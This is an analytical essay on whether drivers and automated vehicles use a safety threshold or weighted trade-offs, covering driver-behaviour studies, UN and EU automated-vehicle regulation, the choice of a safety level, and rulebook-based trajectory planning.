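A pass rate of 100% is weak evidence for the weighted sum, because some weights fit almost any behavior. A safety weight of 1 fits any driver who takes the safest action, and a safety weight of 0 fits any driver who takes the fastest. In front of the accelerating car, waiting is safest and turning is fastest, so a driver with only those two options passes whichever one they choose. With more options, the weighted sum rules out actions that are worse than another on both objectives, and compromises in a non-convex part of the Pareto front.

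Sarkar and colleagues don't report how often random choices would pass under each rule, which would help in interpreting the results. If random choices passed 95% of the time with weights and 40% with a threshold, then 68% for the threshold would be more impressive than 100% for the weights.

They suggest two reasons why weights pass more often. The first is that they found the weights for maxmax and maxmin with an approximate method, which may reach a solution more easily than the exact search for γ. This can't explain the gap under best response, where the method for the weights is also exact. The second is that weighting may simply make the chosen action look more optimal.

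That gap is odd for another reason. Under best response, any action that fits some non-negative weights should also fit some γ. An action that fits a safety weight of 1 is at least as safe as every other, so it also fits γ = 1. One that fits a safety weight of 0 makes at least as much progress as every other, so it fits γ = −1. An action that fits a weight in between is Pareto-efficient. Write s for its safety and p for its progress. Let P be the most progress that any safer action makes, and S the highest safety of any less safe action. Because the action is efficient, P is below p, and S is below s by definition. The switch formula then offers two chances:

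- with γ equal to s, the action scores s, which is enough if s ≥ P
- with γ just below s, the action scores p, which is enough if p ≥ S

Both can fail only if s < P < p < S < s, which is impossible. The only exception is an action with a safety of exactly −1. The threshold should therefore pass at least as many games as non-negative weights do, but at the intersection it passed about a third fewer.

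This argument is inferred from the published formulas, and Sarkar and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. One possible cause is that their linear program, as printed, allows negative weights. Suppose a driver takes an action with safety 0.5 and progress 0.1 when another action offered 0.6 and 0.7. No γ or pair of non-negative weights explains that choice, but a safety weight of 1.2 and a progress weight of −0.2 do. If this happened, up to a third of the choices at the intersection were worse than an available alternative on both scores. Drivers may have followed a rule that the scores leave out, or the computer may have matched their real path to the wrong generated one.

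The drivers may also have made mistakes, which a pass rate does not account for. Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models on recordings of 3,913 road users at the same kind of junction, and the model that fit best was an equilibrium model in which drivers sometimes choose a worse action.

### Why the average level is near zero

The estimated safety weights cluster near the low and high ends of the scale, so Sarkar and colleagues conclude that drivers mostly attend to one objective at a time. The estimates of γ mostly form a single cluster with a mean near 0. They take this as a sign that γ is more stable than the safety weights across situations and reasoning models.

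Much of this contrast could come from how they reduced each range of possible values to one number. For γ they plotted the midpoint, which is near 0 for any wide range, whatever the driver is like. Suppose turning has a safety of −0.9 in half of all encounters and 0.9 in the other half, while waiting is always safer and slower. Under the clipped comparison, every driver with a γ between −0.9 and 0.9 waits in the dangerous encounters and turns in the others. Waiting gives a midpoint of 0.05 and turning gives −0.05, so the average is 0 whether the population is timid or reckless.

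More varied encounters only partly solve the problem. Let the safety of the turn, t, be equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. A driver who waits has a midpoint of (1 + t) / 2, and one who turns has a midpoint of (t − 1) / 2. Averaging over all values of t gives

average midpoint = γ / 2

A population whose true level is 0.8 would therefore appear to have a level of 0.4. On the illustrative safety curve, drivers who want 8.6 metres would appear to want 6.5 metres.

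For the weights, the linear program biases the estimates in the opposite direction, towards the ends of the scale. If all drivers weigh safety and progress equally, they all wait in front of the accelerating car, and the program returns a safety weight of 1. If the oncoming car is further away, so that turning has safety 0.5 and progress 1 while waiting has safety 0.9 and progress 0.1, they all turn, and the program returns 0. The results would suggest that some drivers care only about safety and others only about progress, although all of them weigh the two equally.

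Sarkar and colleagues come close to giving this explanation. They note that a decision to proceed can look more optimal when judged on progress alone than when judged on both objectives. But judging on progress alone describes what the program searches for, and the driver may have considered both objectives.

They also divided the drivers by speed and compared the groups within each combination of location and reasoning model. The groups differed significantly in 72% of comparisons for the weights and 42% for γ. Where they differed, faster drivers had lower safety weights and lower levels. This is better evidence of stability than the averages, because the test compares groups directly, but it has problems too:

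- A difference is harder to detect in a smaller sample, and γ had fewer usable games. Under maxmax at the roundabout, for instance, only 57% of the games gave any estimate of γ, while all of them gave weights.
- The midpoint depends on the encounter as well as the driver. Waiting when the turn has a safety of 0.1 gives a midpoint of 0.55, but waiting when it has a safety of −0.9 gives 0.05. If going would be more dangerous for drivers who approach faster, their estimated γ falls even if their true level is the same.
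- Speed is partly a result of the choice. Somebody who has decided to go is already moving, and somebody who has decided to wait is slowing down or has stopped.

It is therefore still unclear whether γ is more stable. The criticism of the midpoints and the linear program is also inferred from the method, because Sarkar and colleagues do not report how wide the ranges were. Their code is public, so a researcher could check. The fairest comparison would use only games that both rules can explain, keep the whole range for each driver, and fit one distribution of γ and one of the weights to each speed group, as traffic engineers do for critical gaps. Running the original method on simulated drivers with a known, constant γ would also show how much variation the method creates or hides.

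### Predicting choices the estimates have not seen

The prediction test is harder to pass, because the rules have to predict choices that were not used in the estimation. Sarkar and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the games to a training set and the rest to a test set, and repeated the split 30 times. They used the training games to build regression trees, which sort cases into groups by a series of simple questions and predict the average of each group. One tree predicted the weights and another predicted γ, based on the driver's task, the type of location, the reasoning model and the driver's speed.

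The researchers then solved each test game with the predicted value and counted how often the result, wait or proceed, matched the driver's action. They repeated this for several kinds of reasoning, including maxmax, maxmin, Nash equilibrium and models in which one driver anticipates another's simpler reasoning. The baseline gave every driver a weight of 0.5 on each objective.

The estimated values beat the baseline under every kind of reasoning. Weights predicted better than the threshold at the intersection and the roundabout, but worse at the crosswalk. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that satisficing describes drivers best where they are most cautious, such as around pedestrians. A model in which drivers always wait, as a strict reading of the right of way might require, performed poorly.

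Outperforming equal weights shows that fitting either rule to the data helps, but it is a weak test because nobody had reason to think that equal weights were right. The difference between the rules is more interesting, although the crosswalk result comes from 288 games, or about 58 in each test set.

The trees may also have made the threshold look less accurate than it is. A tree needs one number per game, and the study doesn't specify which number it took from each range of γ. Suppose it took the midpoint, and that 70% of a group of drivers turned in front of the accelerating car while 30% waited. The average safety weight is then 0.3. Turning is optimal below about 0.39, so the tree correctly predicts what most drivers did. For γ, the midpoints are −0.95 for those who turned and 0.05 for those who waited, which average −0.65. Turning is optimal only below −0.9, so the tree predicts waiting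 and is wrong for 70% of the group, even though a threshold can explain each driver's choice. A tendency to predict waiting would cause few errors at a crosswalk where nearly everybody waits, which might be why the threshold did better there.

### A much lower level in the 2022 study

In their 2022 study, Sarkar and colleagues estimated γ in another way and got very different averages. They built 1,678 games from left and right turns at the Canadian intersection and several German ones, and tried only five levels of γ for each driver. A game counted as a match if some combination of levels allowed what the driver did. The table gives the match rate for four of their models and the mean γ in the matching games.

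| Model of the driver | Canada, left (1,103 games) | Canada, right (311) | Germany, left (187) | Germany, right (77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-satisficing equilibrium | 69%; −0.84 | 90%; −0.94 | 70%; −0.86 | 53%; −0.85 |
| Accommodating | 82%; 0.82 | 91%; 0.84 | 92%; 0.75 | 82%; 0.79 |
| Best response to simpler drivers | 55%; 0.19 | 65%; 0.30 | 51%; 0.51 | 53%; −0.40 |
| Maxmax | 33%; 0.02 | 43%; 0.27 | 38%; −0.20 | 44%; 0.10 |

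The *safety-satisficing equilibrium*, the model with the falling level described earlier, matched between 53% and 90% of the choices, but this mostly depended on the assumption that drivers have almost no concern for safety. A γ of −0.84 corresponds to a gap of about 1 metre on the illustrative curve.

The averages differ from those of 2023 because γ had to make the observed action the best one in that study, but only an acceptable one in the 2022 study. A lower γ makes more actions acceptable. In the earlier example, the driver can wait (safety 0.9, progress 0), edge forward (0.4, 0.3) or cut in (−0.5, 1), and edges forward. If this action has to be the best under the clipped comparison, γ must be above −0.5, because a driver with a lower level would have cut in. If it only has to be acceptable, there is no such lower limit, because a driver with a γ of −1 is allowed to cut in but may still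 edge forward.

Very low levels can therefore fit almost anything, and recording the lowest level that fits would produce averages close to −1. The study doesn't specify which level it recorded when several fit. Under its printed definition, no action falls below the required safety when γ is −1, so every game should match. The reported rates were only 53% to 90%, so the actual calculation must have been stricter in some way.

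Sarkar and colleagues also doubted the low values. They thought it reasonable to assume that most drivers have moderate levels, between −0.5 and 0.5, so they preferred the model in which a driver responds to simpler drivers. That model matched a smaller share of choices at three of the four kinds of turn and the same share at the fourth. Their preference therefore depends on an assumption about the true distribution of levels, which they did not estimate.

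They were more impressed by the accommodating and non-accommodating models, which together matched every choice in the recordings. But a driver at a junction either waits or proceeds, one model favours waiting and the other proceeding, and γ is a free parameter in both. The perfect joint score is therefore about as uninformative as the 100% pass rate for weights.

The mean γ differs more between these models than between kinds of turn, so it depends at least as much on the assumption about reasoning as on what the drivers did.

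### Thresholds in the feeling of risk

Psychologists can avoid some of these problems by controlling the gap between cars and asking drivers how it feels. In 2010, Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis did this for *time headway*, the time a car would need to reach the current position of the car in front. At 50 km/h, a headway of 2 seconds is about 28 metres.

In *The influence of time headway on subjective driver states* (Siebert, Oehl and Pfister, 2014), 40 people steered a simulated car that followed another at a fixed speed and distance. They rated eight headways, from 0.5 to 4 seconds, for risk, difficulty, effort and comfort on a seven-point scale. The ratings barely changed between 4 and 2 seconds. Below 2 seconds, the drivers felt more risk and less comfort the closer they got. When told to choose the closest comfortable distance, they kept an average headway of 1.78 seconds.

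Siebert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 33 students at 50, 100 and 150 km/h. When headway was between 2.5 and 4 seconds, it explained at most 5% of the variation in felt risk at any speed. Between 0.5 and 2 seconds, it explained 52%, 51% and 37% at the three speeds. At 4 seconds, most students reported no risk, which fits the zero-risk theory better than Wilde's idea that drivers try to maintain a target level of risk.

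These results support a threshold, but a smooth curve could produce a similar pattern. If felt risk were proportional to 1 divided by the headway, it would rise ten times as much when the headway fell from 2 to 0.5 seconds as when it fell from 4 to 2.5, even without a threshold. The researchers also chose where to split the data partly by looking at the ratings, and fitted a separate line to each part.

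Siebert, Oehl and colleagues (2017), in *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, looked for each person's threshold. The headway grew or shrank in steps, first of half a second and then of a tenth, and 18 participants said "now" when the distance began or stopped feeling risky. Another 20 did the same for comfort. The average thresholds were between 1.65 and 1.93 seconds at all three speeds. Thresholds varied considerably between people (standard deviations of 0.55 to 0.73 seconds), but someone with a high threshold at one speed usually had a high threshold at the others (correlations of 0.79 to 0.90).

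This is stronger evidence for a stable personal level than the comparison of speed groups in the drone recordings, because the same people drove at every speed. The method assumes that a boundary exists, since participants had to say when they crossed it. The level is stable when measured in seconds, but in metres it grows with speed. For felt risk, the average threshold was 26 metres at 50 km/h and 76 metres at 150 km/h. A safety utility based only on distance, like the one in the drone studies, would therefore make the same driver look far more cautious at the higher speed.

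A threshold in how safe drivers feel also doesn't show that they use a threshold when they choose. If extra distance stops feeling safer beyond 2 seconds, a driver who uses fixed weights will ignore it too, because it adds nothing to the safety utility. The ratings can't show whether drivers would refuse to go below that level to make progress, since they had nothing to gain by getting closer. When the students in the 2014 experiment chose their own distance, they kept average headways of about 3 to 4 seconds, well above the threshold. They couldn't overtake, so getting closer would have saved them no time, and staying back is consistent with both rules.

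A threshold on perceived risk can generate realistic driving. Kolekar and colleagues set the parameters of their simulated driver from a single volunteer, who drove a track 20 times, half of them normally and half faster than usual. They compared the simulated driver's behaviour with published findings on seven kinds of situation, such as curves, lane widths, parked cars and oncoming traffic. It reproduced the main trends, such as driving faster on wider lanes and keeping nearly the same headway behind slower and faster cars. But after overtaking, it did not fully return to its lane, because it stopped moving over once its risk was below the threshold. Kolekar and colleagues attribute this to satisficing itself. They did not test a driver with fixed weights on the same track, so the comparison can't show that realistic driving requires a threshold.

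### What happens when drivers are in a hurry

Varying how much progress is at stake, for example by putting drivers in a hurry, would better distinguish the two rules. If drivers use a fixed γ, they should refuse the same gaps as before, but if they weigh safety against progress, they should accept smaller ones.

Bärgman, Smith and Werneke (2015), in *Quantifying drivers' comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries*, came close to running this test. On a Swedish airfield, 22 drivers turned left across the path of an oncoming car made of balloons, moving at 50 km/h. The researchers set the gap precisely by having robots control the speed of the driver's car until about 20 metres before the junction. The driver then decided whether to turn before or after the balloon car. In the first set of runs, the researchers asked drivers to turn as they would on an ordinary trip. In the second, they asked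 them to imagine being very late for something important, such as a job interview.

The hurried drivers consistently accepted shorter gaps and took the turn harder. They also knew they were giving up safety. On a 15-point scale, their average ratings for the tightest turn they accepted rose from 5.1 to 7.1 for risk and from 5.6 to 7.1 for discomfort.

This is evidence against a γ that doesn't change with the value of progress. Bärgman and colleagues keep the threshold but propose two. Drivers won't cross the *comfort-zone boundary* without a special reason, and they won't willingly cross the *dread-zone boundary* even with one. A weighted sum explains the same result more simply, with a higher weight on progress when the driver is late. An experiment with one level of hurry can't distinguish between these explanations. An experiment with several levels could, because as hurry increases, the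 accepted gap should stop shrinking at the dread-zone boundary if there are two thresholds, but keep shrinking if drivers use a weighted sum.

The drivers always did the hurried runs second, so practice may have made them bolder. Hitting a balloon is also less frightening than hitting a car, and all the drivers worked for Volvo or a supplier of car safety equipment. These conditions make the exact gaps hard to generalise, but only practice offers another explanation for the change.

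Other evidence suggests that safety comes first in some sense. In the simulator study *The influence of Multiple Goals on Driving Behavior*, one group of drivers tried to save fuel and another tried to save both fuel and time. Both groups gave safety the highest priority when dealing with other road users or a traffic light. Adding the goal of saving time made drivers worse at saving fuel. These results fit an order of objectives with safety at the top. They are also compatible with the balloon experiment if hurry lowers the level of safety that drivers require without removing the requirement.

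The required level may also depend on the other vehicle, as the cut-in study described earlier suggests. A threshold model of human drivers should therefore let γ vary with the driver's motives and the traffic. The more γ varies, though, the harder it becomes to distinguish the threshold model from one that uses weights varying in the same way.

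## Setting the safety level for an automated vehicle

The Swedish drivers turned across smaller gaps when they imagined being late. A designer who wanted to copy a human γ would have to choose between the relaxed drivers and the hurried ones, and could not settle that choice from traffic recordings. A vehicle's γ determines, many times an hour, how much danger it poses to its passengers and everyone nearby, so its designer needs a better reason for choosing it than that people already drive that way.

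### Should the vehicle accept what people accept?

The case for a human-like level rests on predictability and traffic flow. A driver behind an automated car at a stop sign expects it to take the gaps that most people take, and may run into it if it starts and then hesitates. Caution also costs more time than one might think. If cars pass at random, on average one every q seconds, a vehicle that insists on a gap of τ seconds waits on average

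q · (e^(τ/q) − 1 − τ/q) seconds

When cars pass every 6 seconds on average, the average wait is about 4 seconds for a vehicle that requires a 6-second gap, 9 seconds for one that requires 8, and 26 seconds for one that requires 12. Doubling the required gap from 6 to 12 seconds therefore makes the wait about six times as long, and it also delays everyone in the queue behind.

However, the same 6-metre gap can carry different risks for a human driver and an automated vehicle. A person who takes a tight gap may have caught the other driver's eye, which a vehicle can't do, but a vehicle can brake sooner. The estimates of drivers' safety levels are also a poor guide at high speeds, where a crash does most harm. Where Sarkar and colleagues found that these levels differed with speed, faster drivers had lower ones, so a vehicle that copied this pattern would apply a lower safety level as its speed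 increased.

An average safety level can also hide who bears the risk. Sarkar and Czarnecki warn that a vehicle's driving profile could harm older or disabled people disproportionately even when the risk to the whole population stays within its limit. A gap that is long enough for most pedestrians may be too short for one who walks slowly. It makes more sense to set the minimum safety level on other grounds and imitate human drivers above that minimum, for example in how early the vehicle slows to show that it will yield.

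### A required gap from braking distances

One alternative is to calculate the gap from physics. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, does this for several situations. For one car following another, the required distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a until it reacts and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B.

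If both cars travel at 50 km/h, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required distance is 34 metres. It falls to 23 metres if the rear car reacts in half a second. The people in the car-following experiments began to feel at risk at about 26 metres, so RSS can be more or less cautious than they were, depending on the parameters. Setting the safety level now means choosing ρ, a, b and B. This is still an improvement, because engineers can measure how fast a car reacts and brakes, and critics can say which assumption they reject.

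The guarantee holds only if those assumptions do. For example, a front car that hits a wall stops faster than any braking limit allows. Caution also reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. At 50 km/h, a lane of 5-metre cars carries about 1,600 cars an hour with 26-metre gaps and about 1,300 with 34-metre gaps.

RSS also shows that a γ based on distance alone doesn't account for speed. With the same parameters, the required distance rises from 34 metres at 50 km/h to 91 metres at 100 km/h, but a fixed γ on a fixed curve always requires the same distance. A designer can avoid this by basing the safety utility on the actual distance minus the required distance. An action that just meets the requirement then has a safety utility of 0 at any speed, so setting γ = 0 enforces the requirement.

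### What the law asks for

Most legal texts describe the driver that an automated vehicle must match and let the manufacturer set the numerical targets. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for driverless systems. The rules require these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies the rules as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, and gives the benchmark as a "competent and careful" driver.

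The technical regulation requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. It sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which relies on the draft. One of the regulation's few rules about driving is that the system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision", but this doesn't specify a gap for a planner to aim for.

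Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect within about a month. The United Nations (2026) circulated it as a draft on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The practical meaning of "competent and careful" is also unsettled. A British proposal from May 2026, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea and let them use either a reference driver or an approach based on behaviour. A workshop on interpreting the two UN texts first met on 15 October, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

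The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. It suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, and gives minimum times for several manoeuvres. Manufacturers may use other figures if they can justify them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the changes included new provisions for automated valet parking and an end to limits on how many vehicles a manufacturer can have approved.

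| Text | Benchmark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | No unreasonable risk | None for driving performance |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (draft) | Competent and careful human driver | None attached to the benchmark |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as first adopted | No more risk than manual driving in comparable service | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as a guide; minimum times for turns and cut-ins |
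| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers | None |
| US federal rules | No comparable regulation as of March 2026 | None |

Sidley points out that federal law requires American vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A future American standard for automated vehicles would therefore need measurable limits, which the UN text does not set.

Some of the European numbers describe emergencies and should not be used as a vehicle's everyday γ. If another car cuts in while the automated vehicle is closing on it at 60 km/h, the automated vehicle must avoid a crash whenever the *time to collision*, the time left before impact if neither changes speed, is above 1.64 seconds. For a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers, who can't withstand hard braking, the figure is 3.63 seconds. These limits are for testing how well the vehicle responds to somebody else's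 mistake, and they don't permit it to create such a gap itself.

### From a legal gap to γ

The European rule for turning across oncoming traffic is closer to an aspiration level. Normally the oncoming car should not have to slow down. If dense traffic justifies it, the automated vehicle may make the oncoming driver brake, but the time to collision must stay above a minimum. The rule assumes that the oncoming driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s².

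A driver travelling at speed v who reacts and brakes in this way needs v / (2 × 3) + 1.5 seconds, measured at the original speed, to stop before the crossing point. At 50 km/h that is 3.8 seconds, or 53 metres. Suppose the designer applies this minimum when the turn begins, and the turning car needs 3 seconds to clear the other lane. The required γ follows in three steps:

1. In 3 seconds, an oncoming car that does not slow down covers 41.7 metres.
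2. The closest gap is therefore 53 − 41.7 = 11.3 metres.
3. On the illustrative safety curve (d* of 5 metres, σ of 2 metres), γ = erf((11.3 − 5) / 4) = 0.97.

For a slower vehicle that needs 3.5 seconds to clear the lane, the closest gap is 4.4 metres and γ is −0.18, although the legal minimum has not changed. The result also depends on how one interprets the regulation, which requires that the time "never" fall below the minimum. If that still applies as the turning car leaves the lane, the closest gap is 53 metres, and γ is so close to 1 that the curve is useless.

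The law sets a minimum time for the other driver to respond, but the curve scores how close the cars come. A designer who wants to enforce the legal rule should score the time above that minimum, with γ set to 0. A separate score for the closest gap can identify turns that are legal but uncomfortably tight.

### A safe decision and a safe trip

A limit on each decision says little about a whole trip, because small risks add up. If each of n decisions has an independent crash probability p, the chance of at least one crash is

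1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to np when np is small. With p at one in a million, 1,000 decisions give a chance of about one in a thousand. A vehicle that made a new decision every two seconds, each exactly at this limit, would crash about once in 560 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would have 18 crashes a day.

That overstates the risk of ordinary driving, since most decisions are far from the limit, and rechecking the same turn ten times a second does not make it ten times as dangerous. It is more useful to count contested manoeuvres, such as turns across traffic and merges. In those, however, a vehicle that takes the fastest acceptable action will often be close to its limit, because smaller gaps usually save time.

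A designer can work backwards from a rate per hour:

highest crash probability per manoeuvre = deaths allowed per hour / (contested manoeuvres per hour × deaths per crash)

Assuming 20 contested manoeuvres an hour and one death per 100 crashes, the European figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows at most one crash in two million contested manoeuvres. A limit of one in a million would allow twice as many deaths.

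Turning this probability into a gap requires a model of the vehicle's errors. Suppose its prediction of the closest gap has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 metres. To keep the chance of contact below one in a million, it must aim for a gap of 9.5 metres, which is a γ of 0.89 on the illustrative curve. Lowering the chance to one in a billion takes only 2.5 metres more. The increase is this small because the assumed normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare. If the vehicle fails to detect one oncoming car in 100,000, raising γ does not make those encounters safer, because the vehicle has no gap to measure.

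### When the level is too high

A very high γ can leave a vehicle standing in a dangerous place. Besides comparing their models with recordings, Sarkar and colleagues ran simulations in 2022 of three situations taken from the ten most frequent in an American database of events that precede crashes:

- **Clearing a junction.** The light has just turned yellow, a left-turning car is already in the junction, and two oncoming cars may stop or speed through. The turning car should get out without a crash.
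- **Merging before a junction.** A driver in the wrong lane wants to move in front of another car, which should make room.
- **Leaving a parking space.** A parked car should wait for an approaching car to pass before pulling out.

Sarkar and colleagues tried every combination of five levels of γ, from −1 to 1, at a range of approach speeds. For the three cars in the junction, that made 125 combinations. Success there came mainly when the left-turning driver had a low γ. They suggest that cautious drivers would get stuck in the junction, but don't report how many did.

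When neither moving nor staying reaches γ, the driver takes the safer of the two, which is usually staying because it leaves more room from the oncoming cars. At γ = 1, neither option ever reaches the threshold, so the driver always takes the safer one. The next level down in the simulations is 0.5, which requires only 6.9 metres on the illustrative curve. The simulations therefore go from a moderately careful driver to one who never considers progress, and omit the levels in between, where a designer would probably look.

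The result does not mean that a vehicle should have a low γ. In the parking scenario, the parked car should wait, so caution helps it. At the junction, the score for staying put is too high if it covers only the gap to the oncoming cars and leaves out the cross traffic that will soon get a green light. Correcting that score would make the vehicle leave the junction without making it pull out of parking spaces recklessly.

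The measure of success was also lenient, because the simulations counted a crash only when the gap fell to 10 centimetres or less. No model crashed in the junction or parking scenario, but a turn that missed another car by 20 centimetres would have counted in favour of a low γ.

Automated vehicles have blocked real streets too. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that some cars waited a long time for an answer. Waymo did not attribute the stops to a safety threshold of the kind described here. However, a high γ would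 make vehicles need such a fallback more often, and a fallback that works for one car can fail when hundreds need it at once.

Under European law, an automated vehicle that can't continue must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may move off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. A planner that halts whenever no action reaches the safety threshold γ does not meet these requirements, because it could stop the vehicle in the middle of a junction, which is seldom the safest place available.

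### Uncertain gaps and changes of mind

The vehicle has to apply γ before it knows what the other driver will do. Suppose it is considering a turn with three possible outcomes:

| Oncoming driver | Probability | Safety of the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 97% | 0.7 |
| Keeps going | 2.5% | 0.2 |
| Speeds up | 0.5% | −0.9 |

With the safety aspiration level γ set at 0.4, the turn passes if judged by its expected safety of 0.68 but fails if judged by its worst case. It also passes a rule that allows a 5% chance of falling below γ, since its chance is 3%. But one such turn in 200 ends in a near-collision, which no designer should accept. A limit on the chance of falling below γ does not distinguish a slightly tight turn from a near-collision, so the vehicle also needs a much stricter limit on the chance of contact.

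Worst-case planning avoids this problem but can leave the vehicle unable to proceed, because an oncoming driver could always do something reckless. Sarkar and colleagues propose a compromise, a *robust* planner that considers only the driver types that fit what the other driver has done so far. Each type combines a reasoning model with a safety aspiration level, γ. The planner prepares for the least favourable of these types. If the oncoming car starts to slow down, the planner rules out the types that would never yield, and the vehicle can go.

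The formula is less cautious than it sounds because, within each type, it assumes the action that suits the vehicle best. The planner succeeded more often than the equilibrium models, but in the merging scenario it crashed in 5.3% of simulations, the highest rate of the five models. The safety-satisficing equilibrium crashed in 0.7%, probably because its drivers knew each other's γ, which real drivers do not.

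Noisy measurements also make a vehicle switch back and forth when it is near its safety level. If the required gap and the true gap are both 6.5 metres, and the vehicle takes ten measurements a second with independent errors that are typically 10 centimetres, it switches between judging the gap large enough and too small about five times a second.

Engineers prevent this kind of flicker with *hysteresis*, which means using separate levels for starting and stopping. A thermostat works this way, turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. The vehicle might begin a turn only if the gap is at least 6.9 metres (γ = 0.5) and abandon it only if the gap falls below 6.1 metres (γ = 0.3). If the true gap is 6.5 metres, changing the decision now takes a measurement error of 40 centimetres, which happens about once in 30,000 measurements.

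The lower level has to be safe enough, because the vehicle will sometimes complete a turn there. A designer who requires 6.5 metres should therefore set the stopping level at 6.5 metres and the starting level at 7.3, and accept the longer wait. Hysteresis also needs an exception for a car that is already in the other lane. Stopping there may be more dangerous than carrying on, so the vehicle should compare the two risks instead of stopping automatically when the gap drops below the lower level.

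### Testing a range of levels

No formula covers all of this, so a designer has to try different levels and measure what happens:

1. Choose scenarios in which the vehicle should go, scenarios in which it should wait, and some in which waiting is itself dangerous.
2. Fix the safety curve, the list of possible actions and the fallback for when no action reaches γ.
3. Pick required gaps at even intervals in metres or seconds, and convert each to a γ. Even steps in γ would leave large holes near the top of the scale.
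4. Run every level through the same scenarios, with the same starting speeds and the same mixture of other drivers, including reckless ones.
5. Record collisions and their impact speeds, near misses, completed trips and delays, and how often no action reached γ.
6. Discard the levels that exceed the limits on collisions and near misses. From the rest, choose the one that completes the most trips.

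Step 6 applies the threshold rule to the choice of γ itself. The measurements also help to show whether γ is really at fault:

| Result | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many near misses, and some action nearly always reaches γ | The level is too low | Raise γ |
| Few collisions, many unfinished trips, and often no action reaches γ | The level is too high, or the list lacks a way out | Add actions first, then lower γ |
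| The vehicle stops in junctions although it could leave safely | The score for waiting leaves out a danger | Correct the safety utility |
| Collisions after actions that clearly reached γ | The predictions are wrong | Improve sensing and prediction |
| Frequent switching between going and waiting | Noise near the level | Add hysteresis |

After n independent trials with no crash, the designer can be 95% confident only that the crash rate is below about 3/n. A thousand turns without a crash therefore give an upper limit of about one in 333, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million turns. Near misses are more common than crashes, so the designer can compare safety levels much sooner by counting near misses, after checking that the levels with fewer near misses also have fewer crashes.

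## Using ordered objectives in trajectory planning

Testing different levels can determine a single safety threshold γ, but a vehicle has to apply it alongside many other requirements. Several times a second, its planner generates candidate *trajectories*, which are paths with a speed at every point, and compares them on collisions, clearance, lane keeping, speed limits, progress and comfort. Each added objective makes the weights harder to tune, so some planners rank the objectives instead.

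### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the ranking they used for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule gives a trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the trajectory complies and rises with the severity of the breach. The rule for passing a stationary vehicle, for example, is

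violation = max(0, required clearance − actual clearance)

Clearance beyond the required amount does not improve a trajectory's score under this rule. If the rule ranks above progress, the rulebook orders trajectories exactly as the clipped comparison does, with the required clearance as γ.

A rulebook can also leave two rules without any order between them. Trajectory x counts as at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less. Censi and colleagues apply this to a car with an obstacle in its lane:

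| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | no | shortest |
| b | no | yes | no | second shortest |
| c | no | no | yes | second longest |
| d | no | no | yes | longest |

Suppose avoiding blockage ranks highest and path length lowest, with clearance and lane keeping unordered in between. Then b, c and d all beat a, and c beats d because it is shorter. But b and c are incomparable, since each breaks a rule that the other keeps and neither rule outranks the other. Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to pick a trajectory, so its developers add priorities until the order is complete. If they rank lane keeping above clearance, the car squeezes past on b; otherwise it moves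 out on c.

When rules share a rank, developers may also merge them into one rule, for instance by adding them with positive weights, so a rulebook can contain weighted sums within its ranking.

No trajectory is ruled out, so the planner has an answer even when every option is bad. To choose the least bad one, it needs rules that measure how serious a violation is. If a speed rule scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any breach, a car that has to speed gets the same score however long it does so. Counting the seconds above the limit instead favors the shorter breach. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body.

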